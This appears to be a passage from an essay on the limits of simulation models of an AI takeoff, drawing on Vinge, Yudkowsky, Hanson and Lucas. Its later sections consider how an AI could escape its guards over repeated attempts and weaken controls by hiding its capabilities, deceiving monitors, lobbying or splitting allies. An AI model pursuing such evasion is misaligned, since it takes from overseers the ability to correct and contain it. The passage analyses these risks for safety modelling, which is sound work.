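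A search program would be superhuman only within the model's rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In Wossnig's economy, a search program might avoid the wealth tax in a way Wossnig hadn't foreseen, but it couldn't bribe a minister because the model doesn't include any.

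Some models give a cleverer agent no way to do better. The basic race model allows only two moves, so an AI far cleverer than the modeller would play no better. Language-model agents can propose actions that nobody listed, but somebody still has to decide what each action achieves, and for a really new strategy the modeller lacks the understanding to do so.

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) contains a theorem that seems to support the objection, but it does not limit how well a simulated AI could compete. It says that if a truthful machine creates another truthful machine, and knows both its code and that it is truthful, then the creation is less intelligent, as measured by how large an infinite number each machine can name. The creator knows that every number its creation names is correct, so it can name one larger than all of them. This does not mean that a creator will outperform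 its creation at other tasks. Deep Blue's programmers knew its code and could not have beaten it at chess.

A self-improving AI, like the modeller, has to reason about minds more intelligent than its own. Arbital notes that an agent approving the design of a more intelligent successor cannot know exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. niplav's AI didn't have this problem because it knew the exact value of every design it looked at. A modeller could represent the uncertainty by giving the AI only a rough estimate of each successor's quality, and making the estimate rougher the more intelligent the successor is than the AI.

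### Predicting the result instead of the moves

A person can often predict the outcome of a cleverer agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict the turns but is confident of reaching the airport.

Elo ratings can be used to calculate a chess player's expected score against an opponent without knowing any of the moves. A player rated 400 points higher can expect to score 10/11, or about 91 per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

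*Vingean uncertainty* shows how predicting a player's moves differs from predicting whether it will win. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the observer missed, whereas one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

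A takeoff modeller can easily build RandomBlue by accident. If the program picks the AI's action at each step from a list, using probabilities that look plausible to the modeller, each step may be realistic while the AI as a whole is incompetent. The alternative is to leave out the actions and sample the results of whole contests, using a formula like the one for chess. That formula works because chess players have a known goal, fixed rules and a measured difference in strength, but a society meets none of these conditions well.

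An AI's goal may be uncertain. If a driver might not want to go to the airport, being more skilled doesn't make them more likely to end up there. The rules are not fixed either. *What is Vinge's principle?* gives geopolitics as an example of a domain whose known workings put no absolute limits on what someone could achieve.

The difference in strength is the hardest input to estimate, because ratings are calculated from a long record of games and no superhuman AI has competed with governments. A guess can be badly wrong. If the AI's lead were 100 points instead of 400, it would win 64 per cent of contests instead of 91, ignoring draws. Its chance of winning ten independent contests in a row would be 1 per cent instead of 39. The number of attempts matters just as much. An AI rated 400 points below its guards would win only 9 per cent of contests, but if it needed only one win to escape, ten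 independent attempts would give it a 61 per cent chance.

### A society that only runs faster

*The Temporal Singularity* (Spigler, 2018) recounts that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked in 2012 what a virtual society of improving AI agents would look like from the outside and from the inside. Hutter also distinguished between making such a society faster and making its members more intelligent.

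If everything in the society speeds up equally, including its members' thoughts and clocks, they could notice the change only by seeing the outside world slow down. At a million times normal speed, they would wait about 2,700 of their own years for the result of a one-day experiment in an outside laboratory. An outside observer would see inventions arrive very quickly but could not follow the events that led to them, since a year inside would pass in about half a minute.

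The outside observer could, however, record everything and replay it slowly. The replay would show minds of ordinary ability if the society were merely fast, but some decisions would still make no sense if its members were cleverer than the observer. Vinge calls a human-level mind running faster "weak superhumanity", and asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

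The objection is much weaker against a model of minds that are faster than human minds but no cleverer. A modeller can take the rules for a researcher or negotiator of human ability and apply them a thousand times in each time step. This works only up to a point, because a society that has done a thousand years of research can do things that nobody at the start would have thought to include in the model.

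Speed also helps less than it seems to. Spigler expects a simulated civilisation to still depend on the outside world for experimental data, maintenance and manufacturing, although mathematics and philosophy would need it less. If a tenth of the work has to happen at normal speed, all of it together can be at most ten times as fast. Sandberg (2018) adds that faster decisions may be no better, because they may rest on little data.

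Many takeoff models can't distinguish more or faster minds from cleverer ones, because they combine speed, numbers and intelligence in one capability figure. Spigler takes 10^16 calculations per second as a middling estimate for one human-level agent. A computer with 100 times that power could run 100 agents at normal speed, 10 agents at ten times normal speed, or perhaps a few cleverer agents. A model that measures capability by computing power gives all three societies the same score, even though only the third contains minds that the model's author can't imagine.

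### People who change their behaviour

The next objection would apply even if AI never became cleverer than people. The economist Robert Lucas made it in 1976 about the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. As Yudkowsky recounts, the curve came from a period when the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank stopped doing so in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation and the curve shifted, which showed that the trade-off had depended on the bank's policy.

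Any rule fitted to behaviour before a takeoff could fail in the same way. The households in Chen's model spend 85 per cent of their income from work, whatever they expect to happen. If they cut that share to 75 per cent after reading that AI would soon take their jobs, consumption would fall from 54 to 49 per cent of output before AI had replaced any workers.

Publishing a forecast can change the risk it describes. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and governments respond to a forecast by taking precautions that lower the risk by 0.6 points for each percentage point forecast. If a modeller publishes a forecast of 40 per cent, the risk falls to 16 per cent and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 25 per cent lowers the risk to 25 per cent, so it is still correct after governments respond. A modeller can look for such forecasts by letting the simulated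 officials read the model's results, though the 0.6 figure would be a guess.

Lucas's remedy was to model what underlies behaviour, namely people's preferences, the available technology and the limits on resources, and to work out from these what people would do under a new policy. Modellers can do this for households, though with difficulty, but the first objection applies again to an AI far cleverer than the modeller, because the modeller can't work out what it would do.

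Hanson also distrusts such remedies because, as he argued in the debate that Yudkowsky describes, it is far too easy to invent abstractions about distant events. He thought people should rely on those that have already proved useful in familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that extrapolating measured curves is no safer when the causes behind them are about to change, and that people who extrapolate choose different curves and get different answers. Both criticisms are fair, and a takeoff modeller has to choose between measured relationships that may not last and deeper ones that nobody has measured.

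### Reasons other than prediction

One answer to these objections is that these models are built for purposes other than prediction. Epstein lists sixteen, including guiding data collection, finding new questions, revealing the main uncertainties and training people. Some theories came before the data that supported them. For example, physicists looked for radio waves because Maxwell's equations implied that they existed.

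Takeoff models already do some of this work. The 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration showed that laboratories should measure how much a better model speeds up research, even though the threshold was not a forecast. That measurement would be no less useful if an AI were a superhuman strategist.

Some of Epstein's reasons for modelling do not hold here, however. One is to bound outcomes within a plausible range. The highest and lowest results of 2,000 runs bound only what can happen under the listed actions, and a new strategy could lead to something outside them. Another is to offer options in a crisis, which is risky if an AI opponent can respond in ways the model omits. A model that is good for one purpose needs a separate justification for another, which is easy to forget when a minister is shown a model built for teaching.

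### Numbers for vague ideas

Critics of system dynamics also complain that putting a number on a poorly understood idea makes it look settled, since "Public anger: 0.6" sounds like a measurement. The AI Safety Camp team, whose model gives such a number to nearly everything, answers that being specific is different from being confident. They say precision made them less sure. They became uncomfortable with assumptions they hadn't examined once they had to state them exactly enough to calculate with, and their list of known unknowns grew as the model developed. They regard the diagram of causes as the main product and use the simulated curves mostly to check it for consistency.

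That is a good reason to build models, but a weaker reason to publish their output. The people who chose 0.6 know how arbitrary it was, but readers see only the curve. The team had not yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would have shown readers how much the curves depended on such choices. When nobody can measure a quantity, a modeller could publish only the results that hold across its whole plausible range, such as which of two policies works better.

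### What depends on the cleverer mind

In his 2010 survey of formal models, Sandberg called the intelligence explosion the hardest problem in the field, because modelling it seemed to require understanding superhuman minds in general "or at least a way to bound their capacities and growth rates". Bounding what such a mind can do is much easier than specifying its strategies, and bounds are enough for several conclusions. If every improvement cycle takes at least three months, capability can't reach infinity at a finite date, however inventive the AI is. A cleverer mind might find a way to shorten the cycle, but that would change the input without invalidating the reasoning. The number of existing chips and the time it takes to build factories can serve as limits in the same way. Because the people making decisions in laboratories and governments before takeoff are no cleverer than the modeller,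 models of those decisions are also fairly safe from Vinge's objection, though not from Lucas's.

Conclusions about control are much more vulnerable to this problem. In the small model of a capacity and its limiter, the outcome depends entirely on the strength of the response, which is a constant. A real AI system might weaken the response by lobbying against regulation, hiding what it can do or making itself indispensable. Whether an AI can get round a safeguard, deceive its monitors or turn allies against each other depends on what it thinks of, which aggregate curves don't include.

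Hanson, replying to a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, pointed out that a model usually has to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that some omissions push the result in a predictable direction. Leaving out an AI's unknown strategies, for example, usually makes the AI look easier to contain. If a simulated AI defeats a safeguard using only the actions written into the model, the safeguard has a real weakness, provided the model describes those actions accurately, but the safeguard may still be weak even if the AI fails in a thousand runs. This asymmetry is less reliable when the defenders also have advanced AI, because the model omits their inventions too.
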